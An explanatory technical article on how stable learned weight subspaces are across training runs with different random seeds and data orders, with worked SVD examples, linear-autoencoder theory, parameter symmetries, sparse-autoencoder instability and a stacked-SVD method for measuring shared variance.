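# Stability of learned subspaces across random seeds and data order, and how to measure it with the singular value decomposition

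## Training runs, weight matrices and the subspaces they span

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals that pass from one layer to the next. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network does its task well. Training the same network twice on the same data rarely produces the same final weights, because the random choices differ, but the two resulting networks tend to perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of one design from different random starts, and all four had accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%.

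Networks trained with different random seeds or data orders can share a subspace even if they share few neurons. A neuron in one network may have no counterpart in another, but the neurons of each network, taken together, may still respond to the same few directions in their input. Li and colleagues reported signs that groups of neurons spanned low-dimensional subspaces common to several networks, although the particular vectors spanning them differed from network to network. To test for a shared subspace, researchers can stack the weights from several training runs and use the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factorising a matrix, to measure how much of the weights one small subspace accounts for. The result matters to interpretability research, which tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks, usually one neuron at a time.

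### What a run fixes and what it leaves to chance

A run is one complete training of a network, from initial weights to final weights. The researcher fixes the architecture, the training data, the quantity to minimise and settings such as the step size. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the remaining sources of variation between runs. The initial weights are random draws, often from a bell curve around zero. Training computes each step from a small group of examples, called a minibatch, and shuffling determines the sequence of minibatches (the data order). Many image pipelines also crop or flip each picture at random (augmentation), and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. The hardware also adds some variation.

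A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and so determines every number it produces. One program may use a single seed for everything, and another may use several. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which presents a method for models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling, so all three runs in each group went through the data in the same order. A reader who saw only "three seeds" would have assumed that the order varied between runs.

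The random seed does not control variation that comes from hardware. Computers round most numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 from left to right, because each small term is lost in rounding, but it gives 1.01 if the small terms are added first. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into many parts and combines them in a pattern that depends on the chip. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, therefore distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, since a run can repeat exactly on its own GPU and still differ from an identical run on a different model of GPU. Often, repeated runs differ even on the same GPU. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) held everything else constant and found identical results on an ordinary processor,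 but on a GPU the weights drifted apart within 100 steps. Engineers can remove this source of variation with some loss of speed, which Summers and Dinneen put at roughly 15% for the software library they tested. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier language model, as deterministic from end to end.

Training amplifies rounding errors. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and varied one source of randomness at a time over 100 runs. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for shuffling alone, 0.22 for hardware alone and 0.26 for everything at once. They then changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the accuracies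 of the altered and original networks differed by more than ten points. Over many such runs, final accuracy varied about as much as it did with any other source.

Varying any one source of randomness is enough to make runs diverge if training lasts long enough, so the effects of the separate sources do not simply add. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that after 64 passes, varying only the initial weights gave a spread in accuracy of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when all sources varied. After a single pass, any one source gave 25 to 40% less variance than all of them together. For a language model of 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the standard deviation of the final loss at 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order vary, 0.0076 for initial weights only and 0.0072 for data order only. Those estimates rest on five runs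 each, too few to rank the two sources. Accuracy and loss also describe only a network's outputs, so equal spread in them does not show whether runs that start from the same weights end with more similar weights.

### Span, projection and the singular value decomposition

A layer with n units and d inputs has a weight matrix W with n rows and d columns, one row per unit. A "unit" here is anything a researcher might try to interpret on its own, such as a neuron. Each unit multiplies each input by the matching weight in its row and adds the products. Most networks then add a constant and apply a nonlinear function. For an input of a given length, the sum of the products is largest when the input points in the same direction as the row, and it is zero when the two are perpendicular. In that sense, the row is the direction the unit reads from.

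The span of a set of vectors is every vector one can make by scaling and adding them. Two vectors that are not parallel, for instance, span a plane through the origin, which is a two-dimensional subspace. A basis is a minimal set of vectors that spans a subspace. A plane has infinitely many bases, since rotating a pair of basis vectors within the plane gives another basis. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means keeping the part that lies in the subspace and dropping the part perpendicular to it.

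The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the rows of a matrix have the most squared length. Suppose two units with two inputs each have weights (3, 0) and (4, 5), which form the rows of a matrix W. The squared length of the rows projected onto a direction v of length one is vᵀ(WᵀW)v, where WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Multiplying WᵀW by (1, 1) gives (45, 45), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (5, −5). Both vectors are only rescaled, by 45 and by 5, so dividing them by √2 to give them length one yields the singular directions. The rows have squared length 45 along the first direction and 5 along the second, which add up to the sum of the squared weights, 9 + 16 + 25 = 50. The singular values are the square roots of 45 and 5, about 6.71 and 2.24.

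The direction (1, 1) thus carries 45 of the 50, or 90%. Projecting the two units onto it confirms this. Unit 1 has a component of 3/√2 along that direction and unit 2 has 9/√2, and their squares, 4.5 and 40.5, add up to 45. A singular direction summarises the whole layer and need not match the weight vector of any unit. Here, unit 1's weight vector is 45 degrees away from (1, 1) and unit 2's is about 6 degrees away.

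The singular value decomposition of a weight matrix W is USVᵀ. The columns of V are the singular directions in input space, the diagonal of S contains the singular values from largest to smallest, and the entries of U give how much each unit contributes to each direction. The learned subspace of dimension k is the span of the first k columns of V. Its variance capture is the sum of the first k squared singular values divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

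The term "variance" is used loosely here, because statisticians measure variance after subtracting the average row, a step called centring. In the example, the average row is (3.5, 2.5), and subtracting it leaves (−0.5, −2.5) and (0.5, 2.5). The total falls from 50 to 13, the leading direction changes from (1, 1) to (1, 5), and that one direction now captures 100% of the total. The uncentred version shows which directions the layer reads from, including any direction that all its units share. Centring removes that common part and leaves only the differences between units. Weights are better left uncentred because zero is meaningful, since a unit with zero weights reads nothing. Variance capture is therefore uncentred unless otherwise stated.

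### The same function, the same subspace, the same units

Two training runs can produce networks that compute the same function but use different subspaces, or that use the same subspace but differ in their individual units.

Two networks can compute the same function even when their weights are concentrated in different subspaces. Suppose two networks with two layers and no nonlinearities both return their two inputs unchanged. Network A multiplies the first input by 10 in the first layer and by 0.1 in the second, and it multiplies the second input by 1 in both layers. Network B swaps the weights for the two inputs. The networks give identical outputs for every input, yet 99% of A's squared first-layer weights lie along the first input and 99% of B's lie along the second. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out the general case for two-layer linear networks in *Not all solutions are created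 equal*. Multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix Q and the second by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. They use this freedom to choose a solution whose hidden responses form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points.

Two networks can learn the same subspace with different units. Suppose one network has two units with input weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another has two with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. Both pairs span the same plane, but the best match between units has a cosine of 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Braun and colleagues show that, among all the solutions a linear network can have for a task, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have a first-layer weight matrix W = R√S Vᵀ, where the training data determine S and V, and R is any rotation or reflection. R cancels out of WᵀW, so the subspace and its singular values are the same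 in every such solution, but the units can differ. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) note in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that a single neuron in a linear network could therefore represent any feature without changing the output. They also found that ordinary nonlinear networks are not invariant to such rotations, so the linear case does not show whether their units can vary in the same way.

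Matching can also fail when two networks cover the same subspace with different numbers of units. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one network covers a subspace of human faces with six units and another covers it with five. One-to-one matching pairs the sixth unit with an unrelated one, even though the second network covers the same subspace.

Finally, two networks can have the same units but compute different functions. For example, they could share a first layer of two units, with one network adding the units' responses and the other subtracting them. For this reason, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns against expecting measures of function and measures of internal representation to correlate.

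Whether researchers analyze single units or subspaces also changes what they find in trained networks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for double dissociations, in which disabling one part harms task A but not task B, while disabling another part does the opposite. It found strong dissociations between subspaces in recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks, where an analysis of single units had found none. It found a similar result for syntax and meaning in language models, even though the same units took part in both.

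### Comparing weights and comparing activations

The comparisons so far use weights and don't require running the network. Another approach is to feed both networks the same examples and compare their activations, the responses of their units. The two approaches can give different results. For example, a weight of 10 on an input that never varies adds 100 to the sum of squared weights but nothing to the variance of the activations. The two approaches also compare subspaces of different spaces. The rows of W are directions in the layer's input space, so comparing them between runs requires input coordinates that mean the same thing in both, which deeper layers lack until they are aligned. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) instead treats a neuron as the list of its responses to m examples, a vector in m dimensions, and a layer as the span of those vectors. Because both networks receive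 the same examples, these subspaces have common coordinates.

Most earlier work compared layers by their activations. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of units in each layer that correlate most strongly, and its result doesn't change under any invertible linear map of either layer. SVCCA uses SVD to drop the weakest directions before applying CCA, typically keeping 99% of the variance. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) instead weights each direction by how much of the layer's output it accounts for. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), compares which examples have similar activations in each layer. It is unaffected by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but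 it changes when one direction is stretched more than another. In a test of matching corresponding layers between networks with different initial weights, CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, and CCA and its variants at most 15.1%. More recently, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of this kind disagree because some of their measures test stricter criteria than others.

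CCA and CKA both ignore rotations, so two layers can get a perfect score on either even if none of their units match. A high score can also come from very few directions. In *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021) compared the top singular vector of the activations across eight combinations of architecture and task, and found cosines close to 1. They found no consistent result for the second and third vectors.

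### Sparse autoencoders, and why it matters whether a unit recurs

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the first network's activations in the hope of finding units that are easier to interpret. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries at zero. Each entry is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as W_dec f + b_dec. Training minimises squared reconstruction error and keeps the number of active latents low, either through a penalty or, in a TopK SAE, by keeping only the k largest. Each latent therefore has two directions, the row of W_enc used to compute it and the column of W_dec that it scales in the reconstruction. Researchers usually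 use the term "feature" for what a latent responds to.

Each SAE has its own training run and its own seeds, while the network under study stays fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the seed for the SAE's initial weights and kept the data order constant. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the latents had a close counterpart in a second run.

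Latents that change from run to run are a problem for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features and check, for example, that none of them involves deception. Paulo and Belrose point out that such a list makes sense only if there is one correct way to divide up the network. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add more practical worries. This instability prevents other researchers from replicating a finding about a particular latent, and it means they have to work out what each latent means again for every new SAE. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it by acting on a chosen latent also depend on that latent being well defined. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, link the problem to the wider question of whether a detailed account of one model will apply to another, or only the broad outline of its algorithm.

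Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart in another run were still easy to interpret. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable latents reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs across runs, but that each run divides this structure into latents differently.

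## Why a subspace can recur when its units do not

### Linear autoencoders

A short derivation gives every optimal solution for a linear autoencoder, and these solutions share a subspace but not their units. Like a sparse autoencoder, a linear autoencoder learns to rebuild its input, but it has no nonlinear function and fewer hidden units than inputs. Its encoder is a matrix B with k rows, one per unit, and its decoder is a matrix A with k columns. Training minimises the squared distance between the input x and its reconstruction ABx, summed over the data. Baldi and Hornik (1989) derived the solutions in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*.

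The best solutions of a linear autoencoder depend on the principal components of the data, which are the perpendicular directions along which centred data vary most, in descending order. Suppose the decoder A has k independent columns. Every reconstruction lies in the span of those columns, so the best reconstruction of x is its projection onto that span, which is ABx with the encoder B = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. The remaining error is the variance outside the span, so the best span is the one that holds the most variance, which is the span of the top k principal components.

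The columns of A must then span the same subspace as the columns of U, so A = UC for some invertible k-by-k matrix C. Substituting this into the formula for B, and using UᵀU = I, gives B = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀUᵀ = C⁻¹Uᵀ. C cancels in the product AB = UCC⁻¹Uᵀ = UUᵀ, so it doesn't affect the reconstruction. Each row of B is a linear combination of the top k components, with coefficients from the corresponding row of C⁻¹. The rows always span the principal subspace, but a single unit's row can point in any direction within it.

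Suppose the data have three independent coordinates with variances of 9, 4 and 1, and the network has two hidden units. One optimal encoder has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Another has rows (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). For an input (a, b, c), the second encoder's units output a + b and a + 2b. The decoder recovers a as 2(a + b) − (a + 2b) and b as (a + 2b) − (a + b), so this network, like the first, loses only the third coordinate.

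Baldi and Hornik also proved that there are no other minima. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which the error decreases in some direction. They expected gradient descent to produce a C that looks random, and suggested that this was why the link to principal components had not shown up in earlier simulations.

An arbitrary C also makes the singular directions arbitrary. In the second encoder above, 98% of the squared weights lie along one direction, (1, 1.62, 0), and this dominant direction would change with a different C. Runs of this network learn the same two-dimensional subspace, but the singular directions inside it can differ between runs.

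Weight decay removes part of this freedom. It adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared weights of C⁻¹Uᵀ and UC sum to the total of c² + 1/c² over the singular values c of C. Each term is smallest when c = 1, so the penalty is smallest when C is a rotation or reflection, like the matrix R in Braun and colleagues' smallest-weight solutions. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proved that only the freedom to rotate or reflect remains at the minima of the penalised loss, and that the encoder there is the transpose of the decoder. For k = 10, this reduces the number of free dimensions in the solutions from 100 to 45.

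The penalty also shrinks the weights along each component, multiplying them by √(1 − λ/p), where p is the summed squared length of the data along that component, or setting them to zero if p is below λ. Components with different p then have different singular values, so the SVD of the weights can recover each component separately, even though every unit is an arbitrary mixture of them. On images of handwritten digits, Kunin and colleagues compared training without a penalty, with a penalty on the product AB, and with ordinary weight decay. The decoder's singular vectors matched the principal components, up to sign, only with ordinary weight decay.

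The singular values may still be very close together. In one of the paper's synthetic experiments, λ was 10 and p ranged from 400 to 121 over the top ten components, so the formula gives ten singular values between 0.96 and 0.99. When singular values are this close, small errors in the weights can mix the corresponding directions while leaving the ten-dimensional subspace almost unchanged.

### Every gradient is a sum of inputs

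Nonlinear networks have no such formula, but the gradients for their first-layer weights are still built from the input vectors. Let z = Wx be the sums that the first layer computes for an input x. Changing the weight from input j to unit i changes zᵢ in proportion to xⱼ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ. The gradient for row i of W is therefore δᵢx, a multiple of the input. The factor δᵢ differs between units and runs, but x is always a training example.

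After t steps of gradient descent with step size η and weight decay λ, each row equals (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its initial value plus a weighted sum of training inputs. Any part of the initial row outside the span of the training inputs receives no gradient, so it keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, less than 1% of that part remains after 100,000 steps.

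Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, describe where this process ends. When the gradient of the penalised loss reaches zero, weight decay and the error terms cancel, so λW equals minus the average of δxᵀ over the N training examples. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/Nλ) Σ (∇ₓℓ) xᵀ,

where ∇ₓℓ is the derivative of the loss on an example with respect to the input x. For the first layer of a plain feedforward network, the right-hand side depends only on the data, λ and the function the network computes. No individual unit appears in it. If two runs with the same λ reach such a point and compute the same function, they have the same WᵀW, and hence the same singular directions and singular values, even if none of their units match. The earlier example of two linear networks that computed the same function with weights of 10 and 0.1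 in different places does not contradict this, since weight decay would have evened out those weights.

The theorem covers any matrix that multiplies a layer's inputs, but in deeper layers those inputs are hidden activations, which differ between runs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on two image datasets and found that the two sides of the equation were highly correlated at convergence, averaged over five runs.

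In practice, runs compute slightly different functions and often stop before the gradient vanishes. High accuracy does not guarantee a common subspace either. In another experiment, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained two learners on addition modulo 61. Both learners update WᵀW directly, but they use different rules. Both reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, with different matrices.

The data also usually span too large a space to explain a small shared subspace. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, enough to span essentially the whole input space, so something else must make the weighted sums concentrate on a few directions.

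### Targets that depend on a few directions

One explanation is that the task depends on only a few directions in the input. Theorists study this with multi-index models, artificial tasks in which the target is y = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x), possibly with noise, where x is the input and u₁, …, u_k are the k directions that matter. For example, the input might have 1,000 coordinates while the target depends on only two weighted sums of them.

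Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, proved that the first-layer weights of a two-layer network converge to the span of u₁, …, u_k. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random samples of the data.) Their argument starts from the gradient above, whose average for unit i is the average of δᵢx. For inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, this equals the average derivative of δᵢ with respect to x, by Stein's lemma. Since δᵢ depends on x only through the weighted sums in the network and the target, that derivative is a combination of the network's own weight vectors and u₁, …, u_k.

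The target's directions contribute nothing outside their own span, so each step only multiplies the part of the weights outside the span by a matrix. Enough weight decay ensures that this multiplication shrinks that part. With SGD on T examples, the bound on the distance to the subspace falls as √(d/T), so four times as many examples halve the bound. It holds with high probability over both the random initial weights and the random examples, so two runs that differ in both should still end near the same subspace.

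The proof needs strong assumptions. The inputs must be Gaussian with independent coordinates, every step must use a new example, and training must change only the first layer. The weight decay generally has to be large, which can prevent the network from fitting the target well. When Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues removed the weight decay in a simulation with 1,000 units and two inputs, the weights did not converge to the target direction. The theorem also does not determine where the weights settle within the subspace, so the units could be entirely different in every run, and the weights could use only some of the k directions.

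Later work relaxes only some of these conditions. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) treats the span of the first layer as the natural estimate of the target's directions, but cautions that guarantees for gradient training are not obvious because the loss is non-convex. The procedure in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) still trains in stages, fitting the first layer with weight decay, then drawing new random biases, and then fitting the second layer on a separate dataset.

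Networks may also learn some directions much later than others. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes two-layer networks that start from small weights and learn the target's directions one after another. The difficulty depends on the information exponent, roughly the lowest degree of polynomial that correlates with the target. This sequential learning occurs when the exponent is 2. When it is 3 or more, a single step of the procedure studied recovers no signal about the subspace. Two runs stopped partway through training could therefore agree on the easy directions and differ on the hard ones.

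Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, found some evidence of a similar concentration in practical image, speech and language models. During training, the largest singular values of the weight matrices grew disproportionately and the top singular vectors became stable. Weight decay pushed the matrices further towards low rank. Networks that memorised random labels had much higher rank than networks trained on the true labels, which suggests that the structure of the task is partly responsible for the concentration. However, these results concern stability over time within a run, and the directions that settle early in one run may differ from those that settle early in another.

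### Permuting, rotating and mixing units

The linear autoencoder allows any invertible C because it has no nonlinear function between its two matrices. Adding a nonlinear function σ restricts the choice. Multiplying the hidden layer's sums z by a matrix G can leave the network's function unchanged if some invertible G′ satisfies σ(Gz) = G′σ(z) for all z, because the next layer can then multiply by the inverse of G′.

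Researchers distinguish three levels of freedom. A permutation only reorders the units. A rotation mixes them but preserves lengths and angles. A general invertible map can also stretch some mixtures more than others. Each level includes the one before it if reflections count as rotations. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) notes that the freedom to apply any invertible map therefore includes the freedom to permute units, flip their signs and rescale them. The table follows the catalogue in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) and adds the consequences for the weights.

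| Component | Changes that preserve its function | What these changes leave fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers | Any invertible map of the hidden units | The subspace the units read from |
| Nonlinearity that rescales the whole hidden vector according to its length | Rotations and reflections | The subspace, singular directions and singular values |
| ReLU layer (negative values become zero) | Permutations and positive rescaling of each unit | The set of directions the units read from |
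| tanh layer (an S-shaped function applied to each unit) | Permutations and sign flips | The same set, up to sign |
| Query and key matrices of an attention head | Any invertible map of the space they share | The subspaces that the two matrices read from |
| Value and output matrices of an attention head | Any invertible map between them | The subspaces the head reads from and writes to |

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, therefore have different freedoms in their attention heads and feedforward blocks. An attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, scores pairs of positions using only the product of its query and key matrices, so a single query dimension is as arbitrary as a unit in a linear autoencoder. Many language models rotate queries and keys according to position, however, which removes much of this freedom. The feedforward blocks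 apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025), a paper on merging separately trained models, describes permutation as their only freedom.

These symmetries do not explain why ordinary nonlinear networks learn different units. If two ReLU runs differed only by permutation and rescaling, every unit in one would have an exact counterpart in the other. For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues review proofs that, under certain conditions, two networks with the same function must have the same units up to order and sign. ReLU networks can have other, hidden symmetries. For example, a unit whose input weights are all zero outputs zero everywhere whether its bias is 0 or −1. But many ReLU networks have no hidden symmetries, and in experiments these symmetries became less common as layers grew wider.

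Without extra freedom, runs with different units must compute different functions, even if the difference is small. But many sets of units can approximate the same target about equally well. Each ReLU unit adds a crease to the network's output, perpendicular to its weight vector. If the target is a smooth surface over a plane, a network can approximate it with flat pieces that meet at creases in many different places. The weight vectors all lie in that plane, but they can differ between runs.

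### What singles out a particular basis

A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training procedure distinguishes it from rotated versions of itself. Functions that act on each unit separately privilege the basis formed by the units. Suppose two ReLU units receive inputs (1, −1), so their outputs are (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A permutation causes no such difference, because applying the same function to each unit and then reordering the outputs gives the same result as reordering the inputs first, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains.

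Trained networks use these special directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) found that activations tend to align with the basis that the activation function privileges, which is not always the basis of individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feedforward neurons in language models give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoders do.

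A penalty on the absolute values of activations can also single out a basis, because rotation changes their sum. The activations (1, 0) have absolute values that sum to 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71), which sum to 1.41. Such a penalty favours bases in which few units are active at a time. Ordinary weight decay cannot single out a basis, because rotation preserves the sum of squared weights, but weight decay whose strength differs between units can. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) applies a different penalty to each hidden unit of a linear autoencoder. At the global minima, each unit then encodes one principal component, and only its sign is free to vary.

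The optimiser can privilege a basis even when the architecture does not. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the first gradient is (3, 4), plain gradient descent steps along (3, 4), but Adam steps along (1, 1). If the axes were rotated so that the same gradient became (5, 0), Adam would step along the gradient. Its path therefore depends on the choice of axes. The earlier argument about spans also fails for Adam, because its steps need not lie in the span of the inputs.

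Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found what looks like this effect in the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output. Every operation reads from and writes to this vector through full matrices, so in theory its coordinates should have no special meaning. Yet in a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. The kurtosis of the activations, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when extreme values are common, was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

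Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalisation layers, since the effect persisted with a version that treats all directions alike. Rounding was also an unlikely cause, because rotating the trained model barely changed its performance. That left Adam as the most likely cause. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the effect in a small model, though they did not establish how it produces the alignment.

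Adam's preference for certain axes also affects how well it trains. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Adam performed about as well under rotations on the output side of each layer, but worse under rotations on the input side, and worse still when rotations mixed whole layers or the entire network.

A privileged basis does not guarantee that units will match across runs. Adam applies the same update rule to every coordinate, so it does not favour the same coordinate becoming extreme in two runs with different initial weights. Sparse autoencoders use a nonlinear function and are trained to be sparse, but many of their latents do not recur.

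### When components tie at the cut-off

Even in the linear autoencoder, the subspace is unique only if the kth principal component has more variance than the next one. Suppose the data have four independent coordinates with variances of 9, 4, 4 and 1, and the network has two hidden units. The subspace must include the first coordinate, but its other direction can lie anywhere in the plane of the second and third. One run can learn the first and second coordinates while another learns the first and third, and both will have an error of 5.

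A step in Baldi and Hornik's proof shows that turning a learned direction by an angle θ towards an unused component raises the error by sin²θ times the difference between their variances. When the variances are equal, the error is the same at every angle, so all the resulting subspaces fit the data equally well.

If each run's two units read from single coordinates with equal weights, the subspace from one run captures only half of the other run's squared weights. But every solution includes coordinate 1 and lies within the three-dimensional span of coordinates 1, 2 and 3. With ordinary weight decay, coordinate 1 has the larger singular value, so a comparison at k = 1 would show perfect agreement. Comparing both runs with the three-dimensional span would also show perfect agreement. The runs differ only at k = 2, because that cutoff separates the tied components.

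Exact ties are rare, and Baldi and Hornik point out that a slight change to the data removes them. Near ties are a bigger concern. If the second and third variances were 4.0 and 3.9, turning the second direction by 30 degrees would raise the error from 4.9 to 4.925, or about 0.5%. A run that stops slightly early could easily be that far off. Perturbation bounds give an upper limit on how far noise can tilt a subspace, given the gap between the values on either side of the cut-off. When that gap is small, a low score at a single k is weak evidence against a shared subspace, and the comparison needs repeating at a k where the gap is wider.

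## Measuring shared variance with the SVD of stacked weights

Stacking the weight matrices of several runs before applying the SVD makes it possible to test for a shared subspace without matching units between runs. If the units of every run depend on the same few input directions, a few singular directions of the stack will account for most of the squared weights. Measuring how much of the squared weights those directions account for in a run left out of the stack then checks whether they recur.

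### From several runs to one score

1. Train M networks with the same architecture, data and settings, and record which random choices differ between them.
2. Take the n-by-d weight matrix of the same layer from each run, giving W₁, …, W_M.
3. Divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of its summed squared weights. Every run then has the same total.
4. Put the matrices on top of one another to form a matrix X with Mn rows and d columns.
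5. Compute the SVD of X, and divide the sum of its k largest squared singular values by the sum of them all.

The result is the stacked variance capture at k. Statisticians call the method Stack-SVD. *Stacked SVD or SVD Stacked?* (Baharav, Nicol and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in genomics, where each matrix holds one patient's data, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. The genes are the same for every patient, but one patient's cells have no counterparts in another. Neural networks trained on the same data likewise share their inputs but not their units.

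The order of the units cannot affect the score. The squared singular values of X are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, and

XᵀX = W₁ᵀW₁ + W₂ᵀW₂ + … + W_MᵀW_M.

The entry of WᵀW for inputs i and j is the product of each unit's weights on those two inputs, summed over all units. Shuffling the units only changes the order of the addition. Rotating the units also leaves WᵀW unchanged, so two runs can get a perfect score even if none of their units match. The runs can have different numbers of units, as in Li and colleagues' example of six face units in one network and five in another, because WᵀW always has d rows and d columns.

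The formula also saves computation, because a program can add up M matrices of size d by d and find the eigenvalues of the sum instead of building the full stack. The pseudocode below does this and also computes the held-out score defined later in this section.

```
for s = 1 to M:
    W[s] = W[s] / frobenius_norm(W[s])
    G[s] = transpose(W[s]) * W[s]        # d by d, trace 1

stacked(k):
    L = eigenvalues of G[1] + ... + G[M], largest first
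    return (L[1] + ... + L[k]) / M

held_out(k):
    for s = 1 to M:
        V = top k eigenvectors of the sum of all G except G[s]
        score[s] = trace(transpose(V) * G[s] * V)
    return score and its mean
```

### Stacking rows, columns or whole networks

Researchers use the word "stacking" for three different operations, which answer different questions.

| What goes into the stack | Size of the stack | Question it answers | Effect of reordering one run's units |
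|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of W | Mn by d | Do the runs read from the same input directions? | None |
| Columns of W | n by Md | Do the runs write to the same output directions? | Can change the score |
| One flattened vector per network | M by the number of weights | Do whole networks lie near a common plane? | Can change the score |

Stacking columns means placing the matrices side by side, so that the directions belong to the layer's output space. Suppose two networks each have two units, one with input weights (1, 0) and one with input weights (0, 0). If the active unit is unit 1 in one network and unit 2 in the other, stacking rows gives a score of 1.0 at k = 1, but stacking columns gives 0.5. The networks contain the same units in a different order, and column stacking matches units by their index. Column stacking therefore suits layers whose outputs have a fixed meaning, such as the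 last layer of a classifier, where output 3 is the score for the same class in every run.

Flattening turns each network into one long list of weights, so M runs become M points in a space with one dimension per weight. After centring, the points have at most M − 1 components, because their deviations from the mean add up to zero. Four components therefore explain 100% of the variance among five runs, whatever the networks learned, so a plot showing this is not evidence of a common subspace. Reordering a network's units also moves it to a different point, so independently trained networks can be far apart even if they contain the same units.

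Flattened stacks are more common for checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved during training. Here a few components can dominate for a different reason, since successive checkpoints differ by small steps and the network gradually moves away from its starting point. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, compared such trajectories with random walks. In a linear model, a fully connected network and a large image classifier, the sizes of the principal components and the shape of the projected path resembled those of a random walk with drift. A low-dimensional trajectory is therefore weak evidence about what the network learned.

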